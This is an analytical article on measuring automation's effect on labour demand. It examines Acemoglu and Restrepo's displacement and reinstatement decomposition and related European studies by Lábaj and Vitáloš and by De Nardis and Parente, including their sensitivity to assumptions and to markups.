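Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates are lower bounds if industries automate tasks and create new ones at the same time. The problem is more serious for comparisons between periods. In the second row of the table, automation continues at the same pace as in the first, but fewer new tasks appear, and measured displacement more than doubles. Automation can therefore seem to speed up when the creation of new tasks has slowed, and the rule cannot distinguish between the two within an industry.

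Displacement and reinstatement also offset each other across the parts of a broadly defined industry. If statisticians had recorded A and B as one industry, the calculation would give 0.7 log points of reinstatement and no displacement. The results therefore depend on how finely the data divide the economy, which matters when comparing countries whose accounts have different numbers of industries.

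Errors in the data instead inflate both estimates. Suppose no tasks move between labour and capital in an industry, but its measured labour share alternately rises by 2% one year and falls by 2% the next. Sorting the yearly changes by sign would show average displacement of 1% a year and equal reinstatement, though neither occurred. Using five-year averages cuts both to 0.2% a year, because errors in the middle of the window cancel out, leaving only the difference between its two ends. The errors at the ends remain, so the estimates are strictly lower bounds only if labour shares are measured perfectly.

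Acemoglu and Restrepo chose five years to limit such errors. When they repeat the calculation with yearly changes, both displacement and reinstatement are larger, as expected from the example. The pattern over time is similar, with stronger displacement and weaker reinstatement after 1987.

A longer window would remove more noise but make it less plausible that an industry experienced only displacement or only reinstatement. Even five years is too short to smooth out some swings in the business cycle. De Nardis and Parente describe a rebound in Italy's labour share between 2008 and 2013, when the recession reduced other incomes more than pay. Unless the other terms in the decomposition absorb this rise, some of it will count as reinstatement in the industries concerned, even though a deep recession is unlikely to have created many new tasks.

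### How much the other choices matter

Changing σ in the worked example moves the results only a little. The figures are again in log points.

| σ | Substitution | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net change in task content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.7 | −4.1 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | −4.0 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −3.8 | +3.1 | −0.7 |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | −3.7 | +3.3 | −0.4 |

The net change varies proportionally more than its two components because it is a small difference between larger numbers. σ has little effect here because effective prices moved by only 5 log points. Had they moved by 50, lowering σ from 0.8 to 0.6 would have shifted the net change by more than 3 log points. Acemoglu and Restrepo try the same four values of σ on American data, for the whole economy and for manufacturing, and report very similar results. Their lowest value is in the middle of the range that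 Oberfield and Raval later published, so the revised estimate does not by itself overturn the decomposition.

Acemoglu and Restrepo try values for g of 1% and 3% a year before 1987, and zero and 2% after, and describe the differences in their results as very small. Rough arithmetic suggests a somewhat larger effect. If capital receives 35% of value added, changing g by two percentage points over thirty years changes the estimate by 0.2 × 0.35 × 60, or about 4 log points. They estimate that changes in task content lowered American labour demand by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. The figure would be about 9% with g at 2%, and about 13% with g at zero. Task content still moves against labour in both cases, but the size of the shift is less certain than "very small" implies.

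The results can also depend on the order of the steps. One could instead measure the within-industry changes first, using final GDP shares, and then the composition effect. In the two-industry example, this lowers the composition effect from +1.5 to +0.8 and moves the net change in task content from −1.1 to −0.3. A shrinks while its labour share falls, and B grows while its labour share rises, so part of the total change comes from both shifts together, and the order determines which step includes it. In the American data, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the two orders give similar results.

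The baseline leaves out the income of the self-employed, but repeating the calculation for 1987 to 2017 with an estimate of their labour income included gives similar results. The wage index corrects for changes in the make-up of the workforce only for the years after 1987. This inconsistency should matter little. If a better-educated workforce had raised average pay by 0.5% a year before 1987, the substitution effect for that period would be too high by only about 0.035 log points a year.

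### Could factor-augmenting technology be the cause?

All these variations assume that factor-augmenting technology advances at a steady common rate. If it advanced much faster in some industries, that alone might explain the residual. Acemoglu and Restrepo test this by assuming that no tasks moved between labour and capital, then calculating how much technology would have had to improve to produce the residual.

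With σ below 1, a rise in A_L lowers labour's share. In an industry with measured displacement, the required increase is

Δ ln A_L = size of the fall in task content / [(1 − σ)(1 − s)]

For industry A this is 10.9 / (0.2 × 0.4), or 137 log points, so every worker would have to become almost four times as productive at every task within ten years. In industry B, where the labour share rose, capital's productivity would have to rise instead, by 4.6 / (0.2 × 0.3), or 76 log points. Weighting these gains by each factor's share of income gives total factor productivity growth of about 47 log points for the whole economy. This explanation fails because GDP per head grew by only 15 log points.

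For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise find that total factor productivity would have had to grow several times as fast as it did. This is a good argument against factor-augmenting technology as the main cause, but it depends on σ much more than the decomposition does. In the two-industry example, the required growth is only 31 log points at σ = 0.7 and 19 at σ = 0.5. Both figures still exceed the growth of GDP per head, though the gap is no longer enormous at the bottom of the newer range. Measurement error also inflates the required growth, since the test counts every spurious fall as progress in A_L and every spurious rise as progress in A_K.

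Oberfield and Raval provide some independent support for the narrower claim that ordinary responses to prices did not cause the decline. They split the change in the labour share of American manufacturing into the contribution of factor prices and a remainder, which they call the "bias of technical change". Between 1970 and 2010 this bias lowered the labour share by 20 percentage points, and its effect accelerated from 2000. Factor prices offset part of the fall, and their contribution varied little over time. The model of the factory includes only factor-augmenting technology, so a transfer of tasks to machines would appear as biased technical change. Both papers therefore attribute the decline to something other than relative prices, but they use different names for it.

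### What a residual can explain

The name matters because measured displacement in industry A is the fall in A's labour share, less a small allowance for prices. Using displacement to explain that fall is therefore circular, since it only restates that the share fell by more than prices can account for. No data could contradict this explanation, and even if task content "explains" a large part of the decline, that is not evidence that machines were responsible.

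Data could contradict other parts of the decomposition. If labour's share had fallen because activity moved from labour-intensive to capital-intensive industries, the composition effect would have been large and negative. If it had fallen because relative wages changed, the substitution effect would have been large for a plausible σ. If both effects are small, the remaining explanation is a change within industries that was not a response to prices. Attributing that change to automation depends on the model's assumption of competitive markets, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that changes in markups, or in employers' power over wages, would confound their estimates.

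De Nardis and Parente relax part of that assumption by dividing the formula for the labour share by the markup, m. They then subtract an extra term, the change in ln(1/m), to isolate task content. If A's markup had risen from 10% to 15% over the decade, measured displacement would fall from 4.0 log points to 2.3.

Their measure of markups has a similar problem. It equates the change in the markup with the change in the ratio of an industry's total sales to its spending on labour and purchased inputs. The furniture maker from the earlier example sells $1 million of chairs, buys $400,000 of inputs and pays its workers $360,000. If a cutting machine reduces the wage bill to $330,000 while sales and purchases stay the same, the ratio rises by about 4%, although the firm has gained no power over its customers. Nearly half of the fall in the labour share would then count as a higher markup. The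 ratio tracks markups well only if labour's importance in production stays roughly constant, and automation changes that importance. Acemoglu and Restrepo's version can wrongly attribute the effects of market power to automation, and this one can also make the reverse error.

A residual can still be informative when researchers use it to predict something other than the labour share. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. One of its measures of task displacement still starts from falls in industries' labour shares, so the doubt about what caused those falls remains. But the way the measure is calculated does not force routine workers' wages to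 fall behind in the industries where labour's share declined, so the study could have found no such relationship.

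## Results for the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the method to American private industry in two periods, 1947–1987 and 1987–2017. Growth in the real wage bill per head fell by almost half from the first period to the second. The table gives average contributions in percent a year. Its composition and substitution row is the total minus the other published figures, so it also contains rounding errors.

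| Contribution | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.40 | +1.54 | −0.86 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 | −0.12 |
| Composition and substitution | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Wage bill per head | +2.50 | +1.33 | −1.17 |

Slower growth of GDP per head accounts for about 73% of the slowdown, and the shift in task content for about 29%. The two add up to more than 100% because the other terms improved slightly. Faster displacement on its own accounts for only 19%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's abstract lists displacement first among the causes and productivity last, although productivity accounts for much more of the slowdown.

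The wage bill in 2017 would have been about 11% higher without the 10% loss from task content over those thirty years, assuming the same growth in GDP per head. It would have been about 29% higher if GDP per head had instead kept growing at 2.4% a year.

Task content matters much more for the labour share, because slower GDP growth does not by itself change the fraction that goes to labour. Between 1987 and 2017, the wage bill grew 0.21 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP, which lowered the labour share by about 6% of its initial level. The loss of task content was larger, but the composition and substitution terms offset part of it. The labour share fell substantially in manufacturing, construction and mining. In the earlier period, it had fallen substantially only in mining and transportation, which together made up about a tenth of GDP.

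### Was 1987 the turning point?

The accounts are split at 1987 because the data change in that year. The wage bill per head barely grew after 2000, so nearly all of its growth since 1987 must have come before 2000, at about 3% a year, which is faster than in the postwar decades. Task content also shifted against labour mainly from the late 1990s. The change that needs explaining therefore came around 2000.

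Data on new job titles also suggest that reinstatement weakened around 2000. In the series from *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, titles added since 2000 accounted for 9.9% of labour in 2018, less than titles from the 1990s alone had accounted for in 2000. The same series rises steeply between the 1980s and the 1990s, which is inconsistent with a decline that started in 1987.

The data are also divided into 43 industries in the first period and 61 in the second. Finer data tend to give larger estimates of both displacement and reinstatement, so part of the rise in displacement may come from the change in data. The fall in reinstatement is more convincing, because finer data should have raised the estimate.

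David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any other period in nearly 150 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024). This is a reason to doubt that all of the measured displacement was automation, since one would expect more people to have changed occupation if machines were taking over work faster than before. The finding is still compatible with faster displacement, because machines can take over tasks within a job while its title stays the same.

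### Faster automation with slower productivity growth

Productivity growth slowed while automation supposedly sped up, which is also odd because firms automate to save money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that innovation shifted too far towards automation and away from new tasks. New tasks also raise productivity, so creating fewer of them slows growth. If developers concentrate on automation, they may also run out of good opportunities and turn to "so-so" machines that save little.

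They blame this shift partly on the American tax system, which subsidises equipment through tax credits and accelerated write-offs but taxes employment through payroll taxes. They also point to large technology companies whose business models need few workers, and to declining government support for long-term research. They admit that their answers are incomplete, and the decomposition does not test any of these explanations. A rise in markups would also lower the labour share without making production more efficient, so a falling share and slow growth together do not by themselves favour so-so automation as the explanation.

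If they are right, a change in the direction of innovation would have reduced both the productivity term and the task-content term, so the 73% and 29% are not contributions from independent causes.

### Manufacturing

In manufacturing, the wage bill fell in absolute terms between 1987 and 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a price effect to the manufacturing decomposition because manufactured goods can become cheaper relative to everything else. If a factory makes 10% more chairs and their price falls by about 10%, its value added hardly changes, and neither does its wage bill if the labour share is constant.

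Manufacturing output grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 2007, but from the mid-1960s falling relative prices reduced the manufacturing wage bill by 1.3% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced the wage bill by 1.1% a year, or 33% in total, and the price effect reduced it by 40%. These totals appear to be sums of yearly rates, which compound to falls of about 28% and 33%. Shifts between manufacturing industries reduced the wage bill by another 9%.

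Better technology is a main reason why manufactured goods became cheaper, so the price effect is itself partly an effect of technology. Automation can therefore reduce manufacturing pay both by taking over tasks and by lowering prices, although the extra output pushes pay up.

Displacement was faster in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole, but most of the national total came from other industries. Even if manufacturing had paid a quarter of the private wage bill throughout, it would have contributed less than 0.3 of the 0.70 points of displacement a year. Industrial robots work mostly in factories, so they cannot directly explain the displacement in other industries.

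### The mechanisation of agriculture

Acemoglu and Restrepo contrast recent decades with the mechanisation of American farming. They write that agriculture's labour share fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, but their source, Budd's *Factor Shares, 1850-1910* (1960), gives a slower decline. The table shows agricultural figures in percent.

| Year | Wages as a share of farm income | Hired workers as a share of the farm workforce | Adjusted wage share |
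|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 31.5 | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| 1860 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 30.1 |
| 1870 | 25.8 | 36.8 | 19.4 |
| 1880 | 21.8 | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| 1890 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 20.2 |
| 1910 | 14.6 | 24.1 | 16.7 |

The last column estimates what the wage share would have been if hired workers had always made up the same proportion of the farm workforce. This adjusted share reaches 17% only in 1910, and two-thirds of its fall came in the 1860s, when slavery ended. Actual wages stayed at about 26% of farm income in that decade, but freed people joined the hired workforce and raised hired workers' proportion of the workforce from 24% to 37%, so the adjusted share fell steeply.

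The starting value is also implausible. The adjusted figure for 1850 implies that paying everyone who worked on farms, including enslaved people and farmers' relatives, a hired worker's wage would have taken 119% of farm income. Labour's share still falls between 1850 and 1870 under Budd's other ways of treating slavery, so machines may well have displaced some labour. But the adjusted share did not fall between 1870 and 1900, although mechanisation continued.

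Acemoglu and Restrepo's claim that the move from agriculture to industry raised labour demand is also less certain than it looks. Agriculture's share of private income fell from 36% to 20% between 1850 and 1910, and this shift raised labour's overall share if only hired workers' pay counts as labour income.

Budd also gives estimates that credit farmers and their unpaid relatives with a hired worker's earnings. On that basis, labour received on average about 70% of income in agriculture and 60% in industry, so the shift to industry reduced labour's overall share. If only the farmers are credited, the two sectors' labour shares are about equal. Acemoglu and Restrepo discuss the problem in their appendix, using estimates by the economist D. Gale Johnson for 1900–1910. These put labour's share at 45–55% in agriculture and 70% in the whole economy, which halves the gap but leaves the composition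 effect positive. The sign of the composition effect therefore depends on how much of farm families' income is counted as pay for their work.

The rise in industry's own labour share is better evidence that new tasks were appearing. But about half of the rise after 1870 came from an increase in employees relative to business owners, so the nineteenth century is a weak benchmark for how much new work to expect after automation.

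### Pay differences between groups of workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study of wage inequality compared groups of workers as well as industries. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) extends it by adding a measure of new tasks. The 2025 paper divides American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and compares changes in pay and hours between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and hours per person fell by 8.2%. New tasks amounting to 10% of a group's tasks raised its relative wages by 8.5% and its hours by 26%.

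Automation and new tasks together account for 67–84% of the differences in wage growth between groups. Changes in markups and shifts between industries have smaller effects, and factor-augmenting technology explains at most a few percentage points. The comparison cannot show whether automation lowered average pay, because it excludes any gain shared by all groups. It also leaves out inequality within groups.

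Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute argued in 2024 that research attributing the rise in wage inequality to computers has not held up, and that few economists would now emphasise technology alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also reject the older theory that computers raised inequality mainly by making educated workers more productive. Researchers still disagree about how much other causes contributed. For example, if the groups that lost tasks also lost union protection, researchers comparing groups could attribute some of the effect of weaker unions to automation.

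### Data since 2017

The 2025 analysis stops in 2016, and no one appears to have published a version of the 2019 accounts that runs past 2017. The 2019 formula gives a rough update if four-fifths of the change in the labour share is counted as task content and capital per worker is assumed to have grown at about the same rate as g. If the labour share in nonfarm business was in its usual range of 54% to 57% in 2017, its drop to 52.8% by mid-2026 means that task content has moved against labour by 0.2% to 0.7% a year. The average for 1987–2017 was 0.35%, so the shift has not reversed and may have sped up.

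The business sector's labour share fell 3% in the year to mid-2026. By the same rule, that amounts to a loss of task content of about 2.5%, seven times the earlier average. Higher markups could equally explain the drop, so this is not yet evidence about AI. A five-year average would smooth out such swings, but one centred on 2026 needs data up to 2028.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. This count does not measure the displacement effect, because it includes jobs lost to causes such as plant closures and weak demand, even when no task passed to a machine, and leaves out tasks that machines took over without anyone losing a job.

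According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), it is hard to isolate the effect of AI on unemployment figures and benefit claims because they also respond to disasters, economic disruptions and the seasons. Federal records that track workers from one employer to the next arrive four to six months late and do not include occupations.

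Deming, Ong and Summers find that the mix of occupations changed faster in the four years to 2023 than in any period since the 1970s. Those years include the pandemic, and some of the largest changes have other obvious causes. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, as customers moved to online shopping. The data also end only about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

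New tasks may take longer to appear than displacement does. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, but in the figures from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* the large rise in new job titles came only in the 1990s. Not all of those titles came from computers, but if AI follows a similar path, weak reinstatement in the 2020s would be a poor predictor of how much new work AI will eventually create.

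## Results for European countries

The decomposition gives different results for Europe and the United States. Lábaj and Vitáloš (2020), in *Automation and labor demand in European countries*, find that between 1997 and 2016 displacement reduced labour demand in ten European countries by 10.1% and reinstatement raised it by 9.9%, so the two almost cancelled out. In the United States, by the same calculation, displacement reduced labour demand by 12.8% and reinstatement raised it by only 6.7%. European firms can buy much the same robots and software as American ones, so technology alone probably does not decide how people and machines divide tasks.

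### Ten countries and the United States

Lábaj and Vitáloš take their data from the 2019 release of EU KLEMS and divide the market economy into 28 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. They leave out real estate and public services. They set σ at 0.8 everywhere, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, and use each country's average growth in labour productivity as g. Their European averages weight countries by population. Spain is missing because eight of its industries lack data. The table gives cumulative changes from 1997 to 2016, in percent.

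| Country | Wage bill per head | Output per head | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net change in task content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 24.5 | 24.7 | −12.5 | +8.4 | −3.6 |
| Czech Republic | 38.8 | 39.3 | −18.2 | +14.5 | −1.6 |
| Denmark | 14.5 | 14.8 | −14.3 | +13.8 | −0.3 |
| Finland | 30.1 | 25.1 | −13.2 | +14.7 | +1.3 |
| France | 26.2 | 21.4 | −6.2 | +8.5 | +2.7 |
| Germany | 18.4 | 23.4 | −14.5 | +10.4 | −4.7 |
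| Italy | 6.6 | 1.4 | −12.1 | +12.0 | +0.7 |
| Netherlands | 19.5 | 24.7 | −15.7 | +9.3 | −6.1 |
| Sweden | 37.2 | 40.9 | −18.6 | +10.5 | −7.6 |
| United Kingdom | 35.5 | 25.2 | −9.1 | +17.1 | +6.2 |
| United States | 16.4 | 21.8 | −12.8 | +6.7 | −6.6 |

Displacement and reinstatement do not add up exactly to the net change, mainly because they come from five-year averages and the net change does not.

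Output per head accounts for most of the differences in wage-bill growth. Sweden lost more task content than any other country in the table, yet its wage bill grew faster than all the others except the Czech Republic's.

The American row is a useful check on the method. It shows displacement of 0.67% and reinstatement of 0.35% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo found 0.70% and 0.35% for 1987–2017, using a different database and more than twice as many industries. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the periods differ. The European averages, 0.53% a year for displacement and 0.52% for reinstatement, look more like the American figures for 1947–1987.

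The timing also differs between Europe and the United States. In the ten European countries, the wage bill grew in line with output per head until 2008, and the two moved almost together again after the 2009 recession. The United States lost task content mostly between 2001 and 2006 and in the first two years of the financial crisis.

All ten European countries had more reinstatement than the United States, and six also had more displacement. This suggests that American workers did worse because fewer new tasks appeared, not because machines took over old ones faster. The evidence about new tasks is stronger than the evidence about machines. If the calculation starts in 2000, American reinstatement is still the lowest of all, but American displacement rises to 15.6%, more than in any of the European countries except Slovakia. Because of the sign rule, American industries could also have created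 as many new tasks as European ones but automated more at the same time.

Lábaj and Vitáloš find that displacement was larger in countries where robot density grew more, but they find nothing that explains the differences in reinstatement. Finland and the United States, for example, had similar displacement, but Finland had more than twice as much reinstatement.

The average net change across the European countries is close to zero because gains in some countries offset losses in others. Weighted by approximate population, Germany's loss and the United Kingdom's gain cancel almost exactly, and France's gain offsets the combined loss of the other seven countries. Without the United Kingdom, the average net change would be about −1.5%.

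### How far the results depend on the years and industries

Lábaj and Vitáloš repeat the calculation for other periods and with only 14 industries. The table shows the net change in task content in each version, in percent. Data for some countries do not cover every period.

| Country | 1997–2016 | 1997–2016, 14 industries | 2000–2016 | 1995–2016 | 1995–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | −3.6 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −5.0 | −5.9 |
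| Czech Republic | −1.6 | −1.2 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| Denmark | −0.3 | −2.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Finland | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| France | +2.7 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Germany | −4.7 | −4.4 | −6.0 | −5.7 | −7.0 |
| Italy | +0.7 | +1.1 | +4.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Netherlands | −6.1 | −5.7 | −6.0 | −8.0 | −9.1 |
| Sweden | −7.6 | −5.8 | −5.5 | −5.2 | – |
| United Kingdom | +6.2 | +6.4 | −0.5 | +3.3 | – |
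| United States | −6.6 | −6.9 | −9.0 | – | – |

The change in task content is negative in every version for Austria, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States, and positive in every version for France. For the Czech Republic, Finland, Italy and the United Kingdom, the sign depends on the version.

Britain's gain of 6.2% becomes a loss of 0.5% if the calculation starts in 2000, so the whole gain must come from the first three years. In those years the wage bill per head grew by about 18% and output per head by about 10%. New kinds of work seem unlikely to have appeared that quickly and then stopped. The exchange rate may be a better explanation. The pound rose steeply after 1996, which reduced exporters' profit margins, and lower margins raise the labour share even if no new tasks appear.

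Finland's result changes from a gain of 0.3% to a loss of 3.9% when 2017 is added to the period that starts in 1995. The last year in a data release is often provisional, so a data problem seems more likely than a sudden increase in automation.

The start year also affects displacement. American displacement is 12.8% measured from 1997 but 15.6% measured from 2000, although dropping years should not increase a cumulative loss. The five-year averages probably explain this. In the calculation from 1997, gains in the late 1990s offset part of the losses just after 2000 before the sign rule sorts changes into displacement and reinstatement. Starting in 2000 removes those gains, so more of the later losses count as displacement. Changing the start year also changes the industry weights and g.

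The version with 14 industries merges the 13 manufacturing industries into one and three information and communication industries into another. Gains and losses now cancel within the merged industries, which cuts Sweden's displacement from 18.6% to 14.6% and its reinstatement from 10.5% to 7.9% but barely changes the American figures.

Combining the 13 manufacturing industries into one instead raises Denmark's displacement slightly, from 14.3% to 15.0%, and its net loss from 0.3% to 2.9%. If production moves from food to pharmaceuticals, where labour receives a smaller share of value added, the labour share of manufacturing falls. The decomposition counts this fall as a composition effect when the industries are separate, but as lost tasks when they are combined. The growth of Denmark's drug companies could well account for the difference.

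Some of the net changes in task content are also smaller than the error in the decomposition. For the Czech Republic, the productivity, composition, substitution and task-content effects add up to 36.4%, but the wage bill grew by 38.8%. Most of this 2.4-point gap should be error from the linear approximation. Adding the gap to task content, as De Nardis and Parente's method does, would turn the Czech loss of 1.6% into a gain of 0.8%. Denmark's small loss would become a gain of about 1%.

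When the period starts in 2000, the population-weighted net change in task content for the ten countries is still only about −0.3%, because the Italian and French figures rise as the British one falls. The finding that Europe as a whole lost little task content is therefore more reliable than most of the country figures.

Starting in 2000 also allows Belgium and Slovakia to be included. Belgium resembles the United States, with 13.3% displacement and 6.9% reinstatement. In Slovakia, displacement was 24.7% and reinstatement 21.7%, while the wage bill per head grew by 64%. Such large effects in both directions could come from the restructuring of a fast-growing economy or from noisy data, since measurement errors inflate the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement.

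### A decomposition with markups

Lábaj and Vitáloš assume competitive product markets, so any change in firms' markups ends up mostly in their task-content figures. De Nardis and Parente add a markup term in their study of France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1970 and 2017. If m is the markup, the formula for the labour share becomes

m s / (1 − m s) = [Γ / (1 − Γ)] × [(W/A_L) / (R/A_K)]^(1−σ)

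When m = 1, this is Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula. The change in task content in industry i is now

Δ ln s_i + Δ ln m_i − (1 − σ)(1 − m_i,0 s_i,0)(Δ ln W_i − Δ ln R_i − g_i)

The second term adds back whatever part of the fall in the labour share came from a higher markup. The growth of the wage bill for the whole economy then has five parts instead of four.

They estimate the change in the markup from national accounts:

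Δ ln m_i = Δ ln [gross output / (pay to labour + purchased inputs)]

Automation alone can raise this ratio, as in the example of the furniture maker's cutting machine. De Nardis and Parente defend the ratio by citing Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout's finding that the importance of labour and purchased inputs in production changed little in the United States while markups were rising.

When markups do rise, the correction is too small. If the furniture maker raises its prices by 5% and nothing else changes, sales rise from $1 million to $1.05 million and value added from $600,000 to $650,000. The labour share then falls from 60% to 55.4%, or by 8.0 log points, but the ratio of sales to costs rises by only 4.9 log points. The decomposition attributes the other 3.1 log points to the substitution and task-content terms, although no task has moved. The correction falls short because the markup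 is measured as a percentage of sales, while the labour share is a percentage of value added, which is smaller.

De Nardis and Parente use two releases of EU KLEMS, one with 30 industries for 1970–1995 and one with 34 for 1995–2017, and join them at the level of the whole market economy. In some industries and years, estimated pay exceeds value added, so capital income is negative and its logarithm is undefined. In these cases, they correct the sign of the resulting effects.

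In Germany, Italy and Spain, the wage bill has grown more slowly since the early 1990s, mainly because productivity growth slowed. France had no clear slowdown. Falling markups supported the labour share in Germany and Italy, while rising markups since the 1980s explain much of its fall in France and Spain. In every country except Spain, activity moved towards industries with lower labour shares, most of all in Germany.

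Even after accounting for markups, task content shifted away from labour in all four countries. In France and Spain the losses began in the 1980s and grew in the early 1990s. Italy's losses began in the early 1990s, paused in the early 2000s and resumed after 2013. Germany's began around 1995 and became the main cause of its falling labour share in the 2000s. Displacement sped up in all four countries from the 1990s. Reinstatement also rose, though hardly in France, but by less than displacement.

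Labour-market reforms and wage restraint are another possible explanation for the German timing, because they were also holding down pay in those years. If workers lost the power to claim part of firms' profits, the labour share would fall without any change in tasks. With σ at 0.8, the decomposition would still count most of that fall as lost task content.

Low-technology services contributed much of the displacement. They were the main source in Italy, and an important one in France and Germany. Manufacturing contributed more in Germany and Spain. In Italian manufacturing, reinstatement exceeded displacement. In France the largest contribution came from a mixed group that includes farming, mining, energy and construction. The importance of services may be why De Nardis and Parente find displacement more closely related to investment in software than to robots.

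Most displacement in the United States also took place outside manufacturing. They describe it as mainly a manufacturing phenomenon, which overstates the contrast with Europe.

The journal version, *Technology and task changes in the major EU countries* (de Nardis and Parente, 2022), keeps the main conclusions, including higher displacement in low-end services. The result for Germany was very different in an earlier draft, *Task changes and labor demand* (De Nardis and Parente, 2020), where German task content moved in labour's favour throughout and Germany's labour share did far better than in the other three countries.

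The authors called those results very preliminary. The draft measures wages per full-time worker, while the later paper uses an index of labour services. The draft's printed formula for the markup also multiplies pay by purchased inputs, while the later paper adds them. If the calculations used the printed formula, the error would have distorted the results for every country. The 2021 result for Germany is more credible because Lábaj and Vitáloš also find a loss there in all their versions.

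### Why the two studies disagree on France and Italy

For France and Italy, De Nardis and Parente find that task content has moved against labour since the 1990s, while Lábaj and Vitáloš find gains of 2.7% and 0.7% between 1997 and 2016. Both studies use the same release of EU KLEMS for these years and set σ at 0.8.

Much of the disagreement about Italy comes from how the studies treat markups. Italian markups fell noticeably from about 2005, which raised the labour share. Lábaj and Vitáloš do not include markups in their decomposition, so they count most of that rise as a gain in task content, while De Nardis and Parente remove it.

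The two studies agree more closely about Italy before 2000. Lábaj and Vitáloš report that task content rose by 4.7% when measured from 2000 but by only 0.7% when measured from 1997, which implies a fall of about 4% between 1997 and 2000. This estimate is rough because the industry weights and g also change with the start year. De Nardis and Parente also find that Italian task content was falling in the late 1990s.

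In France, allowing for markups widens the disagreement between the two studies. French markups were rising, so removing their effect should make the change in task content more favourable to labour, yet De Nardis and Parente, who remove it, get the less favourable result. The disagreement more likely comes from the different periods studied, because De Nardis and Parente find that French task content was already falling in the 1980s and fell faster in the early 1990s, before the other study begins.

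The number of industries probably has little effect on the net figures. When Lábaj and Vitáloš use 14 industries instead of 28, the net gain rises by 0.5 points for France and 0.4 for Italy. De Nardis and Parente's use of 34 industries should therefore not be enough to reverse the sign for France.

The assumed rate of technical change affects where displacement appears. Lábaj and Vitáloš use one rate for each country, while De Nardis and Parente use each industry's own productivity growth. In an industry where capital receives 35% of value added and productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the national average, using the industry's own rate adds 0.2 × 0.35 × 20, or 1.4 log points, to the loss of task content over twenty years. It has the opposite effect in industries where productivity grows faster than average. Productivity tends to grow slowly in low-technology services,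 so using industry rates may explain some of the displacement found there. The effect on a country's total is smaller because the effects in slow-growing and fast-growing industries partly offset each other.

The studies' different treatments of the approximation error do not help reconcile their results either. Applying De Nardis and Parente's method to the other study would raise its Italian gain by about 1.5 points and leave its French gain almost unchanged.

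Part of the French result may come from the data on farming. Many farmers are self-employed, so statisticians must estimate their pay, and farming is a likely source of the negative capital incomes that require De Nardis and Parente to correct signs. The group that includes farming contributed most to French displacement, so these corrections could affect the results more in France than elsewhere.

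The evidence that France lost task content is therefore fairly good for the years before the mid-1990s and poor for the years since. For Italy after 2000, the answer depends mainly on whether markups really fell, and the measure of markups is too crude to settle that.

### Which workers gain from new tasks

Equal displacement and reinstatement can still change how pay is divided among workers, because those who lose tasks may not be the ones who get the new tasks. Lábaj and Vitáloš (2024), in *Technology and Skill Demand*, compare workers with high, medium and low education in 23 European countries between 2008 and 2020. They calculate displacement and reinstatement for 15 industries in each country, then test whether industries with more of either had larger changes in how pay is divided among the three groups.

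The results are clear only in the 12 richest countries. The table shows the percentage change in the first group's share of an industry's pay, relative to the second group's, for each 10% of displacement or reinstatement.

| Groups compared | 10% displacement | 10% reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| High and medium education | +1.5 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Medium and low education | +1.5 (not significant) | −2.9 |
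| High and low education | +3.0 | +0.4 (not significant) |

Displacement is associated with losses for the least educated workers relative to the most educated, and reinstatement with losses for the middle group relative to both others. The second finding is more surprising because economists usually attribute the loss of middle-skill work to automation. Lábaj and Vitáloš suggest that new technologies create both highly specialised and simple tasks. In the 11 poorer countries, none of the effects is significant at the 5% level.

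Acemoglu and Restrepo had made a similar comparison for the United States with only two groups of workers. They found that reinstatement favoured less educated workers between 1947 and 1987 but more educated ones after that. Displacement favoured the more educated in both periods.

The European pattern holds for values of σ from 0.7 to 1 and for shorter averaging windows of three or four years. But the effects are small compared with the overall change in pay shares. On average, the low-educated group's share of pay fell by 29% over the period and the high-educated group's rose by 27%. The ratio of the high-educated share to the low-educated share therefore grew by nearly 60 log points, compared with the 3% associated with 10% displacement. Most of the change probably reflects the growing number of graduates in every industry.

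The pattern also varies by sex and age. Among men, 10% reinstatement goes with a 4.2% rise in the pay share of the highly educated relative to the middle group. Among women, it goes with a 6.3% fall in the middle group's share relative to the least educated. For workers over 50, reinstatement favours the highly educated over the middle group by 6.9%, but for those under 30 it favours the middle group by 7.0%. Lábaj and Vitáloš call the result for young workers puzzling. New tasks could suit experienced graduates and not young ones, but such a sharp reversal may also mean that the reinstatement measure captures something other than new tasks.

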